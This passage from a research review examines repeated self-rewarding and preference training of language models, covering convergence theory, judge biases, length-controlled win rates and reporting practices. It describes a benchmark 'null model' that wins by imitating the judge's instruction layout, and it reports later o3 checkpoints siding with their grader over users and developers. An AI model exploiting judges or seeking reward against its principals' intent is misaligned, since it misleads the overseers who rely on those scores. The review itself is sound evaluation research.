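A guarantee that every round improves the model is compatible with a plateau. On a benchmark with a standard error of two points, the fifth round's gain would be indistinguishable from no change. If gains halve each round, all the remaining rounds together can add only as much as the last one did. The gains in Fu and Xue's run with clean labels also roughly halved each round. If that pattern had continued, all further rounds together would have added about 1.9 points, as much as the third round did.

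The theorem's guarantee is weaker than the toy example's result, because it only sets an upper bound on the failure rate. The actual rate can rise from one round to the next as long as it stays below that bound.

### How much the theorem credits to repetition

The definition of c weakens the claim about poor starts. Because c covers the seed model too, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, so the start-dependent term can never be larger than the floor, and unlimited rounds can at most halve the first-round cap. For example, with n = 10,000, c = 0.01, γ = 1, δ = 0.5 and the worst allowed start, κ₀ = 100, the cap is 40% after one round, 26% after two, 22% after three and 20% in the limit, leaving out constants and logarithms.

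The paper's rule for how many rounds are enough to erase the seed model's influence has log(c × κ₀) as its numerator. Since c × κ₀ is at most 1, the numerator is never positive, and a single round satisfies the rule. Leaving the seed model out of c would not fix the argument, because the theorem would then assume what it is meant to prove, that every model after the first update is reasonably confident.

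The guarantee is also weaker for long answers. If each token in a 100-token favourite has a probability of at most 90%, the whole answer has a probability of at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. With 5,000 prompts a round, similar to the thousands of pairs in the run by Yuan and colleagues, the floor is above 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Lowering the floor to 10% would take almost four million prompts a round, even without the factors γ and δ.

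### What converges

The theorem bounds how often the model lacks confidence in its favourite answer. It does not measure whether that answer is correct or whether people would like it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* acknowledges that the early rounds do not fit an outside preference, and calls their result internal consistency. The paper also warns in its proof that a growing κ would signal a narrow, overconfident model. But by its own definition, such a model has a κ close to 1, which counts as success in the theorem.

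Log-probability is still a reasonable signal for some tasks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, developed the one-round framework that the newer paper extends. They argue that self-training can't create information the model lacks, but can make its existing knowledge easier to use, since models are often better at checking answers than at writing them. In their tests, picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. A small Phi model also tended to assign higher probabilities to its correct solutions to MATH problems than to its incorrect ones.

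Huang and colleagues call this reward "stylized" and list model-written judgements as a different kind of self-reward. The two kinds can push answer length in opposite directions. Every additional token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so the log-probability reward would shorten answers, whereas answers more than doubled in length when the 70B model graded itself with a rubric. The theorem therefore can't explain that run, although *Why Self-Rewarding Works* cites it as an example of early gains followed by a plateau. The run also showed little sign of slowing, since its two rounds brought nearly equal gains.

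A related reward can make a model more confident without improving its output. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token. After a few updates, the model produced the same character for every prompt. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that several rewards of this kind are equivalent under certain conditions, and that all of them seem to act on entropy.

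### Convergence to what a judge believes

With an outside judge, the model trains toward a target other than its own favourite answers. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse DPO with new pairs each round, labels that follow people's true preferences, and the seed model as the fixed reference. Each update makes the model more likely to write the answers that matter for the next comparison, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per round if each batch is large enough.

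Training only on the seed model's answers needs a number of pairs proportional to 1/ε² to reach an error of ε, while the repeated version needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). For an error of 0.05, 1/ε² is 400 and log(1/ε) is about 3. Gains shrink geometrically here too, but the model levels off at the optimum.

Judges make systematic mistakes, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how these affect repeated training. In its linear regression model, a verifier accepts or rejects data generated by the current model, and the next model trains on the accepted data. The estimate converges geometrically to the verifier's own belief. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

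Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, and each round halves the model's distance from that estimate. A model that starts at 3 moves to 2, 1.5 and 1.25, so its error keeps falling and levels off at 1. A model that starts at −2 moves to −0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.81, so its error drops from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds and then rises towards 1. The same verifier can therefore produce a plateau or a reversal, depending on where the model starts.

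Yi and colleagues saw similar patterns in an image generator that began with 500 handwritten digits and retrained for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. With a strong verifier, quality improved quickly and then levelled off, while weaker verifiers led to an early plateau or a decline.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated retraining on data selected by a reward model maximizes the expected reward. If that reward is only a proxy for human preferences, the same result describes overoptimization.

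Even when the judge's preferences are exactly right, more rounds can make a model favour an answer much more strongly than people do. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies identity preference optimization, a close relative of DPO, using a table of the probabilities that people prefer one answer to another. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time. If the model supplies both the samples and the reference, each round multiplies its odds of choosing A over B by exp(0.1 × step size). With a step size of 10, a model that starts out choosing A and B equally often will choose A 99.3% of the time after five rounds, although people prefer B 40% of the time.

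When preferences are circular and updates are aggressive, the model can swing between answers indefinitely. Equilibrium methods such as SPPO are meant to handle this situation. Chen and colleagues also identify settings that guarantee stability, and find similar behaviour in DPO.

### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, examine reinforcement learning in which the model's most common answer serves as the answer key. If that answer is right, the rewards contain no errors. If it is wrong, the share of wrongly rewarded samples equals the share giving that answer plus the share giving the correct one, so a more confident mistake produces worse training data. For example, 90% of the rewards are wrong when 70% of samples give the most common wrong answer and 20% give the right one, compared with 70% when those shares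 are 40% and 30%.

To test the mechanism, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic with artificially distorted rewards. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Tying the rewards to the model's own predictions strengthened both correct and incorrect updates. Rewards from a model acting as a judge were less closely tied to its confidence overall, but could still be closely tied to it on incorrect answers. Of these analyses, this test of judge rewards is the closest to the rubric-based method.

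Self-training can also fail without a judge. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) analyses linear regression in which each model learns from its predecessor's predictions. Early rounds remove noise, but every round also loses some signal, so the error falls and then rises. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), people's preferences also adapt to what the model produces. A small initial bias can then grow until one answer dominates, unless training includes enough reference data.

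The assumptions account for most of the differences between these predictions.

| Analysis | Source of the training signal | Main simplifications | Effect of more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Self-Rewarding Works* | The model's own log-probability | Confidence never falls below a fixed minimum | Confidence in its own favourites rises to a limit |
| Kim and colleagues | Outside judge with true preferences | Bradley–Terry preferences, fixed features, large batches | Geometric approach to the right target |
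| Yi and colleagues | Outside verifier, possibly biased | Linear regression, growing samples | Geometric approach to the verifier's belief |
| Chen and colleagues | Fixed table of preferences | Fixed, finite set of answers, exact training | Stability, oscillation or collapse |
| Tan and colleagues | The model's most common answer | One correct answer per question | Confident mistakes grow |
| *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* | The previous model's predictions | Linear regression | Error falls, then rises |

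None of the six covers a model like the one Yuan and colleagues built, which writes judgements against a rubric and whose judging changes as it trains. There is also some evidence against the predictions of runaway amplification. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, most runs left the tested traits unchanged or weakened them. Supervised training on the model's own answers sometimes amplified a trait, but the effect generally disappeared when the training was repeated with a different random seed.

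*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that the amount of human-written data matters less than whether something independent decides what counts as success, as the rules do when a program learns a game by playing itself. An answer key does this in mathematics. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that fully closed loops degrade but that practical systems need not be fully closed. The minimum outside signal needed is unknown.

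## Model sizes, judges and round counts behind the claims

Empirical claims about repeated training come from studies that use a narrow range of models, judges and round counts. The table lists 17 of these studies and describes the main run of each. Round counts exclude supervised warm-ups.

| Study | Year | Largest model | Training judge | Benchmark judge | Rounds | Best round | Last round | Repeated runs |
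|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 2024 | 7B | None (dataset answer always chosen) | Accuracy tests | 4 | 4 | Rose slightly | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | 2024 | 70B | The model itself | GPT-4 | 2 | 2 | Rose | No |
| *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* | 2024 | 70B | Answer key | Answer key | 4 | 4 | Rose within noise | No |
| SPPO | 2024 | 8B | PairRM | GPT-4 Turbo | 3 | 3 | Rose | No |
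| *RLHF Workflow* | 2024 | 8B | Frozen reward model | GPT-4 Turbo | 3 | In a chart only | In a chart only | No |
| DICE | 2024 | 8B | The model's implicit reward | GPT-4 Turbo | 3 | 2 | Fell | No |
| *Progress or Regress?* | 2024 | 70B | Answer key | Answer key | 4 | 3 or 4 | Flat or fell | No |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | 2024 | 8B | The model itself | GPT-4 Turbo | 4 | 4 | Rose | No |
| *TIMO* | 2024 | 7B | Answer key and the model's own rubric scores | Answer key | 3 | 1 | Fell | No |
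| Shen and colleagues | 2024 | 123B | PairRM | GPT-4 Turbo | Not listed | Only the best is listed | Not listed | No |
| Jiao and colleagues | 2024 | 8B | GPT-4o's answers, then majority answers | Answer key | 6 | 6 | Rose within noise | No |
| *Mutual-Taught* | 2025 | 8B | Retrained reward model | GPT-4 | 2 | 2 | Rose | No |
| *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* | 2025 | 72B | The model itself, step by step | Answer key | 3 | 3 | Rose | No |
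| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | 70B | The model itself | GPT-4o | 4 | 4 (3 on Arena-Hard) | Rose (fell on Arena-Hard) | No |
| Wolf and colleagues | 2025 | 0.4B | Reward model retrained on new labels | 7B gold model | 4 | 3 or 4 | About flat | 8 in most designs |
| *TPMM-DPO* | 2026 | 3B | Reward model | GPT-4.1-nano | 3 | 3 | Rose (fell with 10% wrong labels) | No |
| Nan and colleagues | 2026 | 8B | Frozen reward model | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo | 3 | 3 | Rose (INPO fell on Arena-Hard) | 3 |

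In nine of the 17 studies, the largest model trained had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and ten studies used a model from the GPT-4 family as the benchmark judge. Most studies stopped after two to four rounds. Only two repeated whole training runs, and one of those used a language model with 410 million parameters.

The column for the largest model also makes some studies look larger in scale than they mostly were. *Progress or Regress?*, Wang and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues all did most of their analysis on models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

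In 11 of the studies, the best score on the main benchmark came in the last round. These runs give only a lower limit on the number of useful rounds, because further rounds might have raised the score. Few runs continued far enough past their peak to show a decline, so the conclusion can depend on exactly when a run stopped.

Wang and colleagues ran SPIN for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B for comparison. The model started at a length-controlled win rate of 8.73% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 5.63%, 7.09%, 4.97% and 8.93% over the four rounds. SPIN would have looked like it was recovering from an early drop if the run had stopped after two rounds, and like a failure after three, but the fourth round brought the model back to about its starting score. That four-point rise is too large to be scoring noise, which is about one point at these scores. Average answer length also varied, going from 1,712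 characters to 1,150, then to 1,705 and 1,404.

### How length control works

Most of the chat studies report AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues compute in two steps. They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. It predicts the log-odds that the tested model's answer wins, as a sum of three terms:

log-odds of a win = quality term + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + difficulty term

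The quality term is a constant for each model. The length difference is the length of the model's answer minus that of the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length. The difficulty term adjusts for instructions on which the reference model is unusually strong or weak. In the second step, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, convert the remaining log-odds to a probability and average over the 805 instructions.

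Suppose a model has a quality term of −0.6, φ is 1, and an instruction has a difficulty term of zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76 and the log-odds are 0.16, which gives a 54% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 35%. If the answer were two standard deviations longer, the uncorrected chance would rise only to 59%, because tanh flattens out.

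Dubois and colleagues also keep the length coefficient φ small with a weak penalty. Without it, a developer could shorten a model's answers to instructions it handles badly, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. The penalty may cause a problem in repeated training. If every answer is longer than the reference by a similar amount, the length term hardly varies, so the regression can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. The penalty then attributes more of the wins to quality, and the corrected score keeps part of the length bonus.

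In a test of the length correction, models were asked to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Corrected scores varied more for other models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 21.6% when concise and 33.8% when detailed, and Claude 2.1 scored 18.2% and 30.3%. Some of this 12-point gap may be fair, since a very short answer can leave out useful content, but it is larger than the gain from most rounds of preference training.

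Length control raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, with a p-value of 0.07. Because these models differ widely in quality, the high correlation doesn't establish that a two-point gap between successive versions of one model matches what people would prefer.

### What length control leaves in

*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, points out that AlpacaEval 2 corrects only for length. Headings, bullet points and a confident tone can still influence the verdict. The regression of Dubois and colleagues could include a term for the number of headings or any other measurable trait, as long as the term is zero when both answers have the same amount of that trait and changes sign when the answers swap places.

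A judge's preference for long answers can also pass to the model it trains. *RM-Bench* compared reward models on how often they chose a concise good answer over a wordy worse one. Language models trained with the more accurate reward models gained more from length control. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tested Starling, a reward model with 34 billion parameters, in place of self-judging. After the first round, the length-controlled win rate was 24.63%, compared with 27.85% for self-judging and 25.47% before any preference training. The paper suggests that Starling may favour long answers.

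The original AlpacaEval did not correct for length because human raters in its developers' data showed a bias similar to the judge's, which makes it harder to decide what to correct. According to Dubois and colleagues, once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the judge's bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Dubois and colleagues use Chatbot Arena as their standard of comparison but note that its voters may also focus on surface features.

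### A constant reply with a top score

Judges also have weaknesses unrelated to length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gives the same reply to every prompt. It scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with length control, 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on the first turn of MT-Bench. The best verified scores from genuine models at the time were 57.5%, 82.6% and 8.96.

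Replies that only praised themselves or asked for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The successful reply imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the judge confused it with the material it was supposed to compare. The researchers refined that reply on public prompts from outside the benchmarks.

Length control made the result worse, raising the win rate of the null model's short reply on AlpacaEval 2 from 76.9% to 86.5%. It added 17 points for an earlier version of the reply.

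This was a deliberate attack, and none of the round-by-round studies reports a model that learned anything like it. It matters here because it shows that an answer can score highly without being useful. Preference training also searches for text that a judge scores highly. But it starts from ordinary answers and moves in small steps, so it is more likely to find milder exploits such as length and formatting.

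Zheng and colleagues called for measures against cheating, but the later studies in the table mostly kept the same tests. Wang and colleagues (2025) and Nan and colleagues (2026) both used AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and the original v0.1 release of Arena-Hard, although they changed the judge.

### Changing the benchmark judge

GPT-4 Turbo normally judges AlpacaEval 2 by comparing other models' answers with its own, so a preference for its own style would lower every other model's score. Nan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini judge the same models, and GPT-4 Turbo gave all of them lower length-controlled win rates. The gap was 6.2 points for the seed model and 10.4 points for the best DENPO model, which beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers when GPT-4o-mini judged but narrowly lost when GPT-4 Turbo did.

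GPT-4o-mini could produce this pattern by favouring its own answers, but it might also more readily give high scores to the style that training reinforced. A test with reference answers from a company other than OpenAI could help separate the two explanations.

The gap between judges was even larger in the 2025 experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, whose best model had a length-controlled win rate 23 points lower with GPT-4o as judge than with GPT-4. Newer judges are therefore not always more lenient. In both studies, the main methods ranked in the same order under either judge, which makes the ranking of methods within a study more trustworthy than the size of a gain. Even so, DENPO's lead over INPO on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 4.6 points with GPT-4o-mini to 2.1 with GPT-4 Turbo.

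Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding on an 8-billion-parameter Llama ended at 35.5% in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* and at 19.9% in the replication by Wang and colleagues. The first used GPT-4 Turbo as the benchmark judge and the second used GPT-4o, but the seed models and the rules for choosing pairs also differed.

### Noise between rounds

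The Arena-Hard scores in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* were 25.1%, 27.4%, 27.6% and 29.1% over four rounds, each with a 95% interval of about two points either way. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between two scores extends about √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points either way. The changes from round to round were 2.3, 0.2 and 1.5 points, so none of them is distinguishable from zero on its own, but the total gain of 4.9 points over the warm-up model is distinguishable from zero.

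The order of the four scores adds some information to the separate steps. If the model had stopped improving after the first round and the scores differed only by noise, they would rise in order one time in 24. The steady rise is therefore mild evidence of improvement after the first round, but it doesn't show in which round the improvement stopped.

All versions of the model answer the same 500 Arena-Hard prompts, so the scores of any two versions share part of their error, which cancels in the difference. Comparing the verdicts prompt by prompt would therefore measure the difference more precisely, but the studies generally publish a separate interval for each score. More prompts would also help, but without the pairing, it would take about 4,000 to detect a change of one point, eight times as many as Arena-Hard has.

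Repeated runs by Nan and colleagues showed that training also adds noise, which more test prompts can't remove. Limited compute is a weak justification for skipping repeated runs at 8 billion parameters, since three rounds of INPO took about 22 GPU-hours, or less than three hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. It is a more plausible explanation at 70 billion parameters.

### Reporting the best round

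Shen and colleagues chose each model's best round by its Arena-Hard score. This makes the reported scores too high on average, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to have a positive error.

Suppose a model has a true score of 28% in all four rounds, and each measurement has a standard error of one point. The highest of the four measured scores will average about 29%. Three times out of four it will come from a round after the first, so a reader will conclude that the later rounds helped when they did nothing. If the scores vary by two points, as final scores did between identical training runs, the highest will average about 30%.

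Selection bias affects the AlpacaEval 2 scores in the same comparison less, because Shen and colleagues selected on a different benchmark. On Arena-Hard, it could account for much of Mistral Large's 2.4-point lead over GPT-4o, but it is too small to explain the differences of 20 points or more between AIPO models of different sizes.

The choice of benchmark can also determine which round is best. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary self-rewarding on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with these results:

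| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 19.82% | **21.66%** | 20.24% | 21.53% |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 12.92% | 15.53% | 15.65% | **18.14%** |
| Arena-Hard | 18.4% | 19.5% | **22.0%** | 21.5% |
| MT-Bench | 5.93 | **6.12** | 6.00 | 6.09 |

The length-controlled win rate suggests a plateau from the second round, while the uncorrected one was still rising in the fourth. The paper's main model comparison gives only the fourth-round scores for this run. The headline claim of *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 9.75-point lead over ordinary self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B, also uses uncorrected win rates, and the lead is 8.0 points with length control.

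Selecting a checkpoint on separate data does no harm. Yuan and colleagues chose their checkpoints using Claude 2's verdicts on 253 validation prompts. That kept the test prompts and GPT-4 out of the decision, though Claude 2 used AlpacaEval's evaluation prompt. Fixing the number of rounds in advance would remove the remaining freedom to choose when to stop.

### Similar judges in training and testing

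If the training judge and the benchmark judge share preferences, a model can raise its score by learning those preferences without becoming more useful. The two judges are linked in several studies in the table. GPT-4 labelled most of the data behind the *RLHF Workflow* reward model. PairRM, the judge for SPPO and AIPO, was also trained partly on GPT-4 data, according to *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. The link is most direct in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, whose models learned to judge from explanations written by GPT-4o and were then judged by GPT-4o on the benchmark.

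Yuan and colleagues used one language model for the training reward and another for much of the evaluation. They acknowledge this problem and suggest it may need deeper analysis than they provided.

A common origin does not guarantee close agreement, however. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compared its models' judgements with GPT-4's on 170 pairs of answers for which GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. The warm-up model agreed with GPT-4 on 51.5% of pairs, about what guessing would achieve, and the later models on 55% to 59%. With so few pairs, the standard error is almost four points. Judges that agree this weakly on single comparisons may still share a small bias, such as one toward well-organized answers, and training on thousands of pairs can amplify it.

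In the DICE study, scores rose and fell in the same pattern on Arena-Hard, judged by a Mistral model, as on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4, so neither the gains nor the decline depended on a GPT-4 judge.

### The missing human raters

Human ratings would be a more direct test, but of the teams in the table, only Yuan and colleagues and the *RLHF Workflow* researchers appear to have used any. Yuan and colleagues had 50 comparisons for each model, which gives a 95% interval of about 14 points either way for a win rate near one half. That interval is narrow enough to confirm a large overall gain but far too wide to detect a plateau. Narrowing it to two points either way would require about 2,400 comparisons per round.

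Chatbot Arena collects votes on that scale, but Zheng and colleagues note that a newly released model typically needs weeks or months to gather enough of them. Evaluating four rounds of several methods would require a separate entry for every model. Researchers therefore use automatic judges, so there is very little direct evidence for the central claim of this literature, that repeated rounds make answers better for people.

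### The distance to the models of late 2026

The largest model in the table is Mistral Large, released in 2024 with 123 billion parameters, and the typical one has 8 billion. The companies behind the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, do not publish parameter counts, so the gap in size is unknown. The benchmarks give a rough idea of the gap in ability. A 50% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 means parity with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, and most of the 8-billion-parameter models in these studies scored below that even after their best round.

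The tasks also differ, because the leading models now work as agents on long assignments, whereas most of the chat studies trained on single replies to single prompts. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, training raised the first-turn score on MT-Bench from 8.32 to 8.74, but the second-turn score fell by up to 0.1. The ordinary self-rewarding control typically lost more than 0.2 on the second turn. If single-turn training can weaken even the second reply, its effect on tasks with hundreds of steps is hard to predict.

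The available comparisons of model size do not support an extrapolation either. Wang and colleagues found almost no gain from self-rewarding at 3 billion parameters and continuing gains at 70 billion. Shen and colleagues found that Mistral 7B improved less than Llama 3 8B or Gemma 2 9B, and concluded that continued gains need a stronger starting model. Both findings suggest that better models might sustain more rounds, but neither study followed a large model until it stopped improving. GPT-4-era judges would also be poorly suited to evaluating such a run today, because they would be grading models much stronger than themselves.

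*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) has the closest measurement on a large commercial model, though the model was trained with reinforcement learning instead of rounds of preference pairs. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one run without safety training and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader.
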